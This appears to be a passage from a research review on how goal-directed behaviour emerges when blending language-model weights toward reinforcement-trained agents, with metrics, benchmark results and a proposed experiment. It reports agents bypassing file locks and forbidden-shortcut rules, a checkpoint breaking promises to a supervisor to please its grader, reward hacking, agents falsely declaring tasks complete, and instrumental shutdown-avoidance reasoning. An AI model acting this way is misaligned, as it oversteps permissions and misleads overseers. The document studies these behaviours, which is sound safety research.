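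Results from Wang and colleagues' method support this explanation. The method removes the parts of the added weight change that would disturb the agent's activations around the tokens that open and close its reasoning and tool calls. Reasoning length then grew almost linearly with merge strength over the useful range, the number of steps stayed at about 178, and success reached 51.2%. The method also rescales the change in each layer and leaves some layers out, so protecting these tokens may not account for all of the results. The sweep also does not involve a path created by reinforcement learning, because Wang's group made the agent by supervised training on transcripts, and the reasoning model learned from the outputs of a larger one.

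## How goal-directed behaviour could be measured along the path

The coding models that Zheng and colleagues blended were already agents at α = 0. A sweep that starts from an ordinary language model might show how goal-directed behaviour begins, but only with a measure that separates pursuing a goal from having the skill to reach it. Researchers have built several candidate measures but tested them on finished models rather than blends.

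### What counts as goal-directed

A model shows goal-directed behaviour when it keeps working towards an outcome as circumstances or obstacles change. A test for this needs a named outcome, such as "the report is in the shared folder", and a set of situations that call for different actions. The folder might accept the file, reject the first upload, or have moved. The model's behaviour is goal-directed to the extent that it chooses, across these situations, the actions that make the outcome most likely, given what it knows and can do.

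If a model uploads the file when nothing goes wrong, it has only followed an instruction once, which a fixed script could also do. A model's statements about the goal are even weaker evidence of goal-directed behaviour. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases, 32% of the 717 closing summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete came from runs that had missed at least one required outcome.

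Capability is harder to separate from persistence. Suppose two agents each complete 9% of the tasks that contain an obstacle. The first can carry out every step when asked, but it tries another way after only 10% of obstacles and succeeds in 90% of those attempts. The second tries another way after 90% of obstacles and succeeds in 10% of those attempts. The success rate alone doesn't distinguish the first agent's lack of persistence from the second's lack of skill.

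Capable models sometimes behave like the first agent. *ComplexMCP* (2026) reports that GPT-5 often treated recoverable tool glitches as final and wrote fluent justifications for stopping, which the paper calls "polite surrender". In *BABA-Bench*, 71% of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished, not because it ran out of actions. The paper's main explanation is that agents did not find the route to the outcome. An agent that cannot see what remains to be done may stop for that reason alone, so the result is not clear evidence of weak persistence.

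### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) based a measure on this idea, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They choose a utility function, which gives each outcome a value, and model an agent pursuing that utility at every level of competence. At each level, they assume the most random behaviour that achieves it, to avoid adding other assumptions about the agent. The MEG score is how much better the best-fitting level predicts the system's behaviour than a uniform guess does.

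For a single decision with n possible actions, this is

MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n)]

where s is the situation, a is the action taken, and π_β gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to β times its expected utility. A larger β means a more competent agent.

In the example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right, equally often. Reaching the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best fit is β = ln 2, which also predicts 80%. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. The table shows the results of the same formula for other mice.

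| Behaviour | MEG for reaching the cheese |
|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 |

A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, but treating the cheese as its goal does not help predict its moves. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high on maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as one that always finds it, because MEG measures how strongly behaviour depends on the outcome, regardless of whether the mouse seeks or avoids the cheese.

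MEG would distort a behaviour curve, because it can rise late even when behaviour changes steadily. Suppose the chance of going towards the cheese rises in a straight line from 50% at α = 0 to 100% at α = 1. At the midpoint the chance is 75%, but MEG is only 0.13, or 19% of its final value.

It can also produce false jumps. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if their first actions differ and lead them into different situations. Two neighbouring blends could differ in this way.

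MEG does not separate effort from skill either. A mouse that always tries to reach the cheese but misjudges its position 20% of the time also scores 0.19. For a language model, the outcome has to be something in the environment rather than the model's own text, because any deterministic system is perfectly "goal-directed" towards producing its own actions. The calculation also requires running many policies in that environment, and the experiments used a grid of only 40 squares. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes a related score, which divides a policy's likelihood under a more goal-directed way of sampling policies by its likelihood under a less goal-directed one.

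### Separating the use of an ability from the ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's result with the best result its own abilities would allow:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of random actions, and R_c is the result the model would get if it fully used its relevant abilities. A score of 1 means the model uses those abilities fully, and a score of 0 means it does no better than random.

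In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm and it builds 16 cm, its GD is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. If its skill allows only 16 cm, the same tower gives it a GD of 1.

To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues test each ability separately. Each measurement of a block's height has a typical error of 10%, and a model can measure as often as it likes. In the separate test, the model only has to report one block's height. A simulation then adds the errors from that test to the true heights and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Another task requires two towers of nearly equal height, so the model must think through the possible arrangements. In a harder version, the model must also build the towers while 20%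 of its actions go wrong and 20% of the status messages contain irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The last task combines all of these abilities.

The tests covered eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025, all long since superseded. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before building its towers. GPT-4o built specified arrangements almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. Text length did not explain the drop in measuring performance.

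The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a direct test of persistence, where a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they were still well below what its abilities allowed.

The method assumes that models use their abilities more fully on short tasks than on long ones. A model that made equally little effort on both would look fully goal-directed. The method also measures only pursuit of the goal stated in the prompt, so it would miss any other goal that training had instilled.

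In a sweep, R_c has to be measured again at each α because the model's abilities also change. Near α = 0 the score may become unusable. If full use of a blend's abilities would raise the tower by only 0.2 cm over a random choice, an error of 0.2 cm in its average result changes GD by 1. Plotting R, R₀ and R_c as separate curves is safer there. Everitt and colleagues also excluded runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps. With blends, that rule could remove many of the runs in which the model stalls.

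### Judging actions by what the model seems to know

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) address the same confusion of goals with ability in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by examining a model's activations. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through grids towards a goal square, with the whole grid visible in its prompt. They also trained a small network to read the positions of the agent, goal and walls from the model's activations.

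On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, so the agent may often have been heading for the goal with a faulty map. This evidence is suggestive at best, because with only four possible moves some matches will occur by chance, and the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better overall (87% compared with 83%).

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for internal states that represent the next subtask in a programming problem. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, they could usually read out a description of the subtask several tokens before the model began to write the code for it. Transplanting the same activations into the model while it worked in a different programming language usually made it carry out the same operation. The state lasted while the model wrote the code, but models of this size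 did not robustly continue towards the subtask when they met an obstacle. A readout like this could reveal a plan in an interpolated model whose output is still clumsy, but it would not show that the model would follow the plan.

### Parts that can be plotted separately

A single score for goal-directedness could rise smoothly even if one of its components changed abruptly, so the table divides goal-directedness into four behaviours, each with its own curve over α.

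| Behaviour | Example test | What to plot | Length of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting to act unprompted | The user only asks questions | Share of runs with an unrequested change | One turn |
| Persisting after an obstacle | A tool fails or a file is locked | Share of obstacles followed by a new attempt | A few steps for one obstacle, long for endurance |
| Adapting the means | The usual route stops working or becomes unnecessary | Change in the route chosen | A few steps |
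| Pursuing the goal against instructions | Only a forbidden shortcut still works | Difference in shortcut use between matched situations | Usually several steps |

Goal-directed behaviour could be measured by how often a model starts to act unprompted. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions with user messages that only asked "how" or "why". Kimi K3 made unrequested changes in 31 of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. These counts depend on what qualifies as a change. A human reviewer disagreed with the automated judge on three of ten cases, all of them edits to comments or documents that did not affect how the program ran. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) gives agents no task at all, but without a specified outcome it is hard to tell whether their activity is directed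 at a goal.

Measurements of goal-directed behaviour can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code ordinary tasks with and without a paragraph stating what it was allowed to touch. Removing the paragraph raised the share of runs with out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. The software around the model also had a large effect, with much lower rates in a system that asks before continuing. A sweep therefore has to use the same prompt and software at every α.

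Persistence after an obstacle varies with the obstacle. When Lim and Neo made a file read-only, each of the three models tried to get around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), where tools fail at random 15% of the time, GPT-OSS-20B never retried immediately after a failure. The same model pursues the goal square competently in the grids used by Arghal and colleagues.

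A more persistent model is not always more goal-directed. In a task from *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), the current goal could become a worse choice than the alternatives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals in only 10 of 40 runs. Some of the weaker models tested by Everitt and colleagues got stuck repeating the same measurement. A persistence test should include situations in which stopping is right and count repeated identical actions separately from new approaches.

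One way to measure goal-directed behaviour is to test whether an agent adapts its means to the situation. Arghal and colleagues placed a locked door between the agent and its goal, with a key elsewhere in the grid. The agent collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. This drop shows that the agent mostly fetched the key because it needed it. An interpolated model that picked up the key equally often in both grids would be collecting keys out of habit, however often it reached the goal.

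Lim and Neo repeated the locked-file test with an explicit rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra no longer got around the lock in any session, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100. The three models had seemed almost equally persistent without the rule, so the curves for persistence and disobedience along the interpolation path could have quite different shapes.

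*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) ran a broader test, giving ten models seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's cloud credits without approval. Models took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure was available and in 37 of 210 when it was blocked. They also used a permitted shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it no longer helped with the task, which suggests that they took it partly because it was useful.

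Most of these tests can be short, but endurance needs a long task, because only that can show whether a model still pursues the outcome after dozens of setbacks. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes such work as nested loops of setting a goal, acting and checking the result. A final score doesn't show when a run went wrong, so *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) estimates the risk of failure at each turn. That risk is also better to plot against α than the final score, because compounding over many turns can make a steady change in risk look abrupt in the score.

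### Controls for blended models

A model near α = 0 may not follow the format that an agent test expects. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) describes a Qwen model that, before reinforcement learning, often answered a question and then began writing the user's next message. This broke the evaluation software and made the model's score drop sharply.

Answer format can account for most of a measured difference. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, re-examined four 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. With standard scoring programs, the average gain on multiple-choice tests in other subjects was 22.5 points. With a program that recognised an answer wherever the model clearly stated it, the gain in the same outputs was only 4.0 points. But in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained differently, almost none of the gain came from format.

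The same problem could make persistence appear to change abruptly when it doesn't. Suppose a model retries after 60% of obstacles at every α, but the share of its commands that the software can read rises from 5% at α = 0.4 to 95% at α = 0.6. The measured retry rate would jump from 3% to 57%. Rescoring the outputs with a more tolerant program would expose the error. Counting only readable responses would also help, though the few at low α may not be typical.

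For single decisions, one can fix the format by writing the start of the model's answer. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) gives base and aligned models a partly written answer with only the decision left to fill in, and tests each model with both a plain prompt and a chat format. With the same partial answer at every α, one could read the log-odds of "retry" against "stop" directly. This method cannot show whether the model would generate the option of retrying on its own.

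Longer tests need a fixed starting point as well. A weak blend may never reach the obstacle, and the few runs that do may be unusually easy. Lim and Neo avoided this problem by giving every blend the same transcript up to the obstacle and scoring only what follows. But a base model tends to continue whatever text it receives, so a transcript of a persistent agent could make it look persistent too. Ending the transcripts at the first obstacle would reduce this risk.

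A low score may also mean that the blend can no longer do the task. The model at each α should therefore attempt the task without the obstacle, and then with the obstacle and an explicit instruction to use the alternative route. If it follows the route when told to but rarely tries it otherwise, it can carry out the route but lacks the tendency to look for one. If it fails even when told, the persistence score is weak evidence of how goal-directed it is.

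Attempts and successes should be plotted as separate curves. An attempt is an action that would advance the outcome if it worked, so announcing a retry does not count. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues record whether the agent tried the official route, whether that route worked, whether the agent completed the task and whether it took the shortcut. When the official route was blocked, agents took the shortcut in 17.6% of runs but completed the task in only 12.0%, so measuring completion alone would have missed some runs in which the agent took the shortcut. Even attempts depend partly on skill, because an agent has to recognise that another option exists.

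Another check is to compare behaviour in matched situations. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) recommends changing one feature of the environment and measuring the resulting change in behaviour in log-odds. Among other features, the paper varied whether an unsanctioned action would achieve its purpose. In the shortcut experiment, blocking the official route raised the log-odds of taking the shortcut by about 2.4. A blend that acts at random would take the shortcut about equally often in both situations, so the difference in log-odds would be near zero even if the overall rate were high. Repeating the comparison at 11 values of α, with 210 runs in each situation, would take 4,620 runs.

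## Where goal-directed behaviour would turn on

None of the studies described so far measures goal-directed behaviour at a series of α values between an ordinary language model and a reinforcement-trained version of it, so any estimate of where such behaviour would appear relies on analogy. Goal-directed behaviour could grow gradually along the path, switch on at a single threshold, or appear in parts, each with its own threshold. All three hypotheses assume that the model at α = 1 is more goal-directed than the model at α = 0.

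### Whether reinforcement learning adds goal-directedness

Reinforcement learning should make a model more persistent, because it rewards results, and a model that tries another route when the first one fails will succeed more often than one that gives up. But a model can also earn reward by answering single questions better, which takes no persistence, and recent comparisons of models at different stages of training have given conflicting results.

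OpenAI's o3 shows the clearest increase. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model does what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They fine-tuned two copies each of an early and a late checkpoint, giving each copy a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and later choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

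The early checkpoint broke its promise in 40% of runs when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and in 24% when they described it as rewarding honesty. The late checkpoint did so in 87% and 9% of runs, respectively. In log-odds, the effect of the documents grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. Goal-directed behaviour requires changing actions to suit the outcome, and the late checkpoint did this far more than the early one.

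A second experiment counts against the explanation that later checkpoints simply absorb documents better. It tested four checkpoints on coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the effect of the documents grew during training whenever they put the grader in conflict with another authority. The effect changed much less when the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of these and European law.

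The growth was clear on short Python problems and the promise task, but results were mixed on agentic coding and problems with an ethical dilemma. On other tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints hardly differed, and both took actions aimed at the grader in about 40% of transcripts. The earliest checkpoint had already undergone some reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show how the model behaved before that training.

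A result in the opposite direction comes from OLMo 3, a family of open models with published checkpoints from each stage of training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) examined instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same useful intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. They gave 76 prompts to 16 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and had GPT-4o judge whether each response showed instrumentally convergent reasoning. The table shows eight of the checkpoints.

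| Checkpoint | Responses with instrumental reasoning (%) |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 38.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38.2 |
| Step 200 | 46.1 |
| Step 450 | 35.5 |
| Step 800 | 22.4 |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1 |
| Final model | 11.8 |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise during reinforcement learning and a later fall. The rise is doubtful because most of it happened before reinforcement learning began, and the peak at step 200 is only six responses above the DPO checkpoint. The fall is better supported. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental reasoning and 3 started, a split that chance would produce about one time in fifty. The rate also fell in the 32-billion-parameter version, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

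The trend in the smaller model nevertheless depends on a single judge, GPT-4o. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same responses, and the two judges agreed on 75.0% of them after supervised fine-tuning and 88.2% at the end. Those percentages exactly match the shares of responses that GPT-4o marked as free of instrumental reasoning. The average gap between the judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score at both checkpoints. These matches would be expected if Gemini had scored nearly every response zero, and in that case its agreement with GPT-4o does not support the trend.

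The test's limit of 1,024 tokens per response may also matter, because this model reasons before it answers. If training lengthened the reasoning, later checkpoints may have reached the limit before describing a plan.

Even a real fall would concern only one kind of goal. The prompts are questions about what the model would do in a story. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a reward for correct mathematics or code gives little direct incentive for self-preservation or deception. The model could have become more persistent at solving problems while writing less about avoiding shutdown.

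Separate training runs can also differ. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained Olmo and GPT-OSS models on programming problems whose tests the models could cheat. As a control, they ran the same training with the cheats disabled. The models learned to cheat in most settings, but only sometimes became more broadly misaligned. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model misbehaved in 65% of trials on a test called Frame Colleague, while the model from a second run that differed only in its random seed did so in 39%.

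Before reinforcement learning in that study, Golechha and colleagues used synthetic documents to teach some models about the cheats, and this step alone made two of the four models more misaligned. For such models, the difference between the original and final checkpoints would include this earlier change, so it could not all be attributed to reinforcement learning.

Researchers therefore have to test the premise for each pair of models and each goal. The path between two models has no onset to find if the trained model is no more goal-directed than its starting point, or if the starting model already pursues the goal under a different prompt. Qwen3-8B was an example of the second case, because its training mostly reactivated a way of reasoning it already had.

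### Gradual growth, one threshold or several

If the premise holds for some pair of endpoints, goal-directed behaviour would appear to grow gradually when the endpoints do not strongly favour opposite actions, or when the model switches actions at a different α in each situation.

The best evidence that goal-directed behaviour would grow gradually comes from the code study by Zheng and colleagues, in which the output changed smoothly from slow programs to wrong ones. This evidence is limited because both endpoint models were already agents and differed little. The nearly straight movement of weights during reinforcement learning is even weaker evidence, because behaviour did not keep pace with the weights. Style traits also change gradually, but retrying after an error can be a single decision, so it might appear abruptly.

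Goal-directed behaviour would turn on at a single threshold only under stronger assumptions. Its parts would have to depend on one shared state, such as a mode in which the model treats a conversation as a task to finish, and the two endpoint models would have to strongly favour opposite states. The nearest precedent is the thinking tag in the sweep by Wu and colleagues, which went from appearing in almost no responses to appearing in all of them between α = 0.4 and 0.6.

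Other results make a shared state more plausible. Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, which would make sense if one underlying quality affected all of them. In Qwen3-8B, replacing activations along only eight directions per layer removed most of the accuracy gained from reinforcement learning.

These analogies are imperfect. Everitt and colleagues compared models from different companies, which differ in many ways at once, and a common quality could still grow gradually between two versions of one model. Long reasoning appeared well before the thinking tag, and the tag switched on at different values of α on different tests. An agent makes many decisions over a long task, so its behaviour would have a single threshold only if nearly all of them changed together.

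Under the hypothesis of separate thresholds, the parts of goal-directed behaviour depend on different changes to the weights, or some parts start closer to their tipping point than others. Persisting after an error might then appear first along the interpolation path, followed by looking for another route to the goal, and then by breaking a rule to reach it, though the order could differ.

Some results are consistent with this. In the sweep by Wu and colleagues, the blends could solve most competition problems some of the time well before they could solve them reliably. The agents Lim and Neo tested were almost equally persistent but differed in whether they obeyed an explicit rule. In experiments by Golechha and colleagues, models could learn to cheat on tests without becoming much worse elsewhere.

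The hypothesis is easy to support, since two measures will usually reach their midpoints at slightly different values of α, if only because one test is harder. It explains something only if it predicts the order in which the measures change, and that order recurs when researchers repeat the training. Separate thresholds can also look like gradual growth. If four measures jump sharply at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 respectively, their average rises in steps that a noisy sweep could not distinguish from a straight line.

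The parts of goal-directed behaviour still seem more likely to turn on at separate values of α than at a single one. In the sweeps that tracked several parts of one change, such as the length, accuracy and closing tag of the model's reasoning, the parts shifted at different values of α. How sharply each part of goal-directed behaviour would turn on is much less certain, because none of those sweeps involved an agent that had to overcome obstacles.

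### Agents in games and simulated bodies

Researchers have studied agents trained entirely by reinforcement learning for much longer than they have studied language-model agents. The reinforcement-learning agents are small networks that play games or control simulated bodies, and their performance can shift very suddenly when their weights are changed.

In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) examined agents in 27 environments, from balancing a pole to playing Atari games. They measured how each agent's return, the total reward it collects in one episode, changed as they moved its weights along the policy gradient. This is the direction in which the return should rise fastest over a very small step. In almost every environment, some checkpoints had a "cliff" in that direction, where the return stayed level or rose for a short distance and then dropped steeply.

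In a follow-up test, the researchers counted a drop as a cliff only if the return fell by at least half within the first tenth of the distance examined, and if the drop covered at least a quarter of the range of returns seen in that environment. They chose 12 checkpoints next to a cliff and 12 others, and ran a few real training steps from each with two algorithms. With A2C, the older algorithm, the agents next to a cliff lost reward on average in all eight settings, by 0.3% to 8.5%, while the other agents gained in seven of the eight. With PPO, which limits how much each update can change the agent, the average change was never more than 0.4% in either group. The A2C results show that the cliffs were not just an artefact of plotting.

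An agent can thus lose its ability to reach a goal when its weights move only a short distance, even in a direction that training would favour. But this is weak evidence about interpolation, because the path does not end at a second trained agent. The experiment also shows how agents lose performance, and they may gain it differently.

Steepness also depends on scale, and Sullivan and colleagues note that any continuous drop looks instantaneous on a wide enough axis. The choice of threshold creates a similar problem. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), agents trained by evolution strategies, which improve a network through random variation, tolerated weight changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as agents trained with PPO did, depending on how the researchers defined losing the task.

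Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, interpolated between agents trained to make simulated bodies hop, walk or run. In each environment, they sampled 500 pairs of agents from the same training run and 500 pairs from different runs, and built 100 blends of each pair. They counted a blend as collapsed if its return fell below 10% of the worse agent's return. Between agents from different runs, long stretches of blends often had very poor returns. Blends of agents from the same run almost never collapsed, and in the plotted examples, the two agents could be hundreds of thousands of training updates apart.

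This result agrees with other findings for image and language models that share an origin. It also shows that blending can preserve the ability to pursue a goal over many steps, but not how that ability first appears. In the plotted examples, both agents already performed about equally well. The count over 500 pairs would also not reveal a sudden gain. If one agent's return is 500 and the other's is 5,000, the blends' returns could stay at 500 until α = 0.7 and then jump to 5,000 without any collapse.

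Their analysis of failures is more informative. They applied many different single training updates to the same agent, and for some agents up to about 10% of the updates gave an unexpectedly poor return. The failing agents usually collected reward at almost the same rate as the successful ones until one sudden misstep. One simulated walker's gait looked much the same until just before it fell, which ended the episode and all further reward. A sudden drop in return can therefore come from one mistake by an agent that is otherwise pursuing its goal as before.

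### Attempts and completed goals

The same difference between pursuing a goal and reaching it could mislead researchers who test blends of language models. A worked example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the chance that a blend attempts a goal follows a logistic curve with slope 20, centred at α = 0.4:

attempt(α) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(α − 0.4)))

Success once attempted follows the earlier 20-step example, in which each step succeeds with probability 0.80 + 0.19α. The chance of completing the goal is then

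complete(α) = attempt(α) × (0.80 + 0.19α)²⁰

| α | Runs with an attempt | Success once attempted | Runs with a completed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 1% | 0.0004% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 3% | 0.05% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 7% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 98% | 17% | 16% |
| 0.8 | nearly 100% | 37% | 37% |
| 1 | nearly 100% | 82% | 82% |

Attempts go from 10% to 90% of their total rise between α = 0.29 and 0.51. Completed goals cover the same range between α = 0.48 and 0.97, so most of their rise comes after attempts have almost stopped rising. Completions reach half of their final level at α = 0.82, about twice the α at which half the runs contain an attempt.

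A tester who counts only successes would therefore place the onset at much too high a value of α. In 100 runs at α = 0.4, that tester would see about 4 completed goals and miss about 46 failed attempts. Completions also rise over a range of α more than twice as wide as attempts do, so a fairly sharp change in the model's tendency to pursue goals would look gradual.

The size of the error depends on the starting model's skill. If every blend could complete the 20 steps almost perfectly, the two curves would coincide. The error is largest for long tasks and weak starting models, which are the conditions one would expect when interpolating between a base model and a trained agent.

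### Blending back to weaken a disposition

The order in which dispositions and abilities appear also matters for a possible safety method. Suppose reinforcement learning has given a model useful skills and an unwanted disposition, such as getting around locked files. A developer could try to weaken the disposition by interpolating the weights back towards their values before that training. This helps only if the disposition fades before the skills do.

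Reducing α would not help in the worked example. Suppose the model is attempting something harmful, and the ability we want to keep is success on ordinary 20-step tasks. Going back from α = 1 to 0.6 cuts success on the ordinary tasks from 82% to 17%, while the model still attempts the harmful goal 98% of the time. Completed harm falls from 82% to 16% of runs, so a test that counts only completed harm would show a large improvement. But because the model still tries, better tools or an easier opportunity could bring the harm back.

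Dilution looks better if the disposition appears only at a higher α. Suppose its curve has the same slope but is centred at α = 0.8. Reducing α from 1 to 0.6 then cuts attempts from 98% to 2%. How useful the diluted model is depends on the length of its tasks. It still succeeds at 91% of single steps, compared with 99% at α = 1, but at only 17% of 20-step tasks.

There is little evidence about which order is more common. The early gains of the RELEX models suggest that a developer could blend back a long way without losing much accuracy on mathematics problems. But when Yuan and colleagues cut the weight changes unique to an agent to a third of their size, its performance dropped sharply. Small losses at each step also compound over a long task, so diluting the weight changes will probably hurt an agent more than a model that answers single questions.

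Blending back cannot remove a disposition that the starting model already has, and it can strengthen one. If GPT-4o's scores for OLMo 3 are right, going all the way back to the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint would make instrumental reasoning about twice as frequent as it was at the end of training.

### An experiment that could decide between them

A decisive experiment would start with a model that can already use tools but has had no reinforcement learning. Researchers would then train it with reinforcement learning on tasks where obstacles are common and the reward depends only on the final outcome. Before interpolating between the weights of the two models, they would test whether the trained model tries to achieve goals more often than the original. If it doesn't, they would need a different pair of models.

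Researchers should train at least three models with different random seeds, because results differed quite a lot between seeds in Golechha and colleagues' experiments. It would also help to train one model on demonstrations of the same tasks and compare its path with those of the models trained by reinforcement learning. If the same onset appeared in that model, it would not be specific to reinforcement learning.

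Eleven blends, from α = 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, are enough for a first sweep. If more than a fifth of a behaviour's total change happens between two neighbouring blends, the researchers could halve that interval three times, to a spacing of 0.0125. Further blends at α = 1.25 and 1.5 would show whether the behaviour was still growing when training stopped.

The researchers would then test each blend for the four parts of goal-directed behaviour (acting unprompted, persisting, adapting methods and defying instructions), using the controls for format and skill described earlier. They would record attempts and completed goals separately.

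Fifty scenarios for each behaviour, with 20 samples of each scenario, give 1,000 runs per behaviour at every α. Twenty samples are enough to distinguish a scenario in which the blend acts about half the time from one in which it nearly always or nearly never does. The full 1,000 runs help with measuring rare behaviours. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, with 168 runs per model, found that agents seldom broke instructions for instrumental reasons. By the rule of three, zero cases in 168 independent runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 runs. Runs that share a scenario are not fully independent, so the real limits would be somewhat higher.

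One path would take 4 × 1,000 × 11 = 44,000 runs, and three paths would take 132,000, not counting the controls and the finer grid. Most runs could start at the obstacle and last only a few steps. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for attempts.

| Result | Gradual growth | Single threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition width of each behaviour | Above 0.5 | Below 0.2 | Below 0.2 |
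| Midpoints of the four curves | Anywhere | Within 0.05 of each other | At least 0.1 apart, in the same order for every seed |
| A single scenario | Intermediate rates over a long stretch of α | Switches at the common threshold | Switches at the threshold for its behaviour |
| Effect of a new prompt | May shift or reshape each curve | Moves all four midpoints together | Can move one midpoint without the others |

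The cut-offs are arbitrary, so the researchers should fix them before they see any curves. They should also be ready for mixed results. For example, if each scenario switched sharply at its own α, the average across scenarios could still change gradually, and a developer would learn little from it about what the model would do in a particular situation.

Four unrelated behaviours could happen to switch at the same α, so matching midpoints would not prove that one shared state controls them all. To test for a shared state, the researchers could compare the activations of a blend just below the threshold with those of a blend just above it, using only the persistence scenarios. They would then add the difference to the lower blend's activations in the other three kinds of situation. If a shared state exists, the other three behaviours should appear too, and adding a random vector of the same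 size should not produce them.
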